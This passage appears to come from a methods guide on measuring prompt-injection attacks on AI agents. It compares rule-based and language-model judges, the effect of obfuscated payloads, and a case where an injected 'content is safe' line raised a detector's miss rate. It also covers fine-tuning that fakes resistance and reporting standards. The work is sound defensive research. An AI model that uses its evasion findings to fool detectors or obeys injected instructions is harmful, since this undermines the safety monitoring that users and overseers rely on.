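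Ying and colleagues gave all 14,560 DeepSeek Harness runs to two judges. One was a program that looked for specific evidence, such as a tool call with the right recipient, and the other was a language model that read the whole record.

| Verdict | Rule-based judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full success | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Partial compliance | 2.0% | 7.3% |

The two judges nearly agreed on how often attacks fully succeeded but not on how often they partly succeeded. The language model judge counted an attack as a partial success if the agent quoted the target text, got some details of a tool call wrong, or changed its plan without completing the attack. Combining full and partial successes would have given a rate of 7.6% with one judge and 12.6% with the other.

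The judges' overall totals also overstate their agreement on full success. For attacks that used obfuscation, the rule-based judge found a success rate of 13.6% and the language model about 9%. The rule-based judge therefore counted about 52 more successes in 1,120 runs, slightly more than the gap between the judges' overall totals. On the other runs combined, their totals were almost identical. Ying and colleagues suggest that obfuscated attacks sometimes produced a tool call or target word without the agent doing what the attacker wanted.

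The unaltered payloads succeeded about 5.5% to 6% of the time. Obfuscation raised the success rate to about 2.4 times as high according to one judge and 1.6 times according to the other, so its measured effect depended heavily on which judge scored the attacks.

To limit such errors, the tester can give the judge only the evidence it needs. In the tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, a program extracted the relevant field, such as the text of an email, and a language model answered a yes-or-no question about it. People who checked a sample of the automatic scores agreed with 97.2% of them. This approach also reduces the risk that an injection influences the judge. When Biswas's attacks included a line telling the Qwen detector that the content was safe, the detector's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%.

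People should check a sample of both plain and obfuscated runs without being told which is which. Aljumaily and colleagues had two people label the same 200 runs, and they agreed on 96%. Most disagreements were about whether a paraphrased or malformed attempt counted as doing what the attacker wanted. An early check by one of the two had already led to a rule change, so that reading a secret file alone no longer counted as obeying an instruction to email the secret to the attacker.

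Some runs can't be scored. In the same experiment, 13% of the attack runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with empty or undecodable output. If obfuscation makes such output more common, counting these runs as failures will exaggerate the degradation. The tester should report them separately and show how the result changes if they all count as successes.

A model can also appear to resist attacks because it has stopped working properly. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Mistral Nemo to resist injections, and its resistance rose by 82 percentage points. But before fine-tuning, the model made a tool call for 65 of 89 prompts with no injection, and afterwards it did so for only one. Its resistance rose because it had almost stopped using tools, not because it had learned to reject the attacker's requests.

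The same researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and its resistance rose from 22% to 84%. In 73 of 90 attacks, the model called the tool that the user's task required and not the attacker's. Calling the right tool is much better evidence of resistance, although it doesn't prove that the model completed the task correctly.

A defence can also block attacks but leave the agent unable to do most of its tasks. *Beyond Instruction Override* tested an adapted version of CaMeL, a system that restricts which data can determine an agent's actions. The defence cut attack success from 17.0% to 1.3%, but even with no attack, agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

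### What to publish

At a minimum, a published test should include:

- the four-outcome table for each type of obfuscation and each target model, with the plain versions of the same payloads beside it
- the exact versions of the detector and target models, the detector's threshold, and how the tester chose it
- the false-alarm rate at that threshold, on ordinary documents and on harmless text with the same obfuscation
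- the number of payloads, the number of runs of each, and whether later attempts repeated a text or changed it
- the marker action's rate without an injection, the results of the comprehension check, and how often the model completed the user's task
- the rule for success, with partial and unscorable runs listed separately, and how often human reviewers agreed with the scores
- intervals for the payload degradation and the end-to-end success rate that keep related payloads together

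These tables should come with the individual records, with one row per run listing the payload, version, detector score and outcome. Other researchers could then apply a different threshold without rerunning the target model. To test a different detector, they would also need the input texts, but they could still reuse the recorded outcomes.
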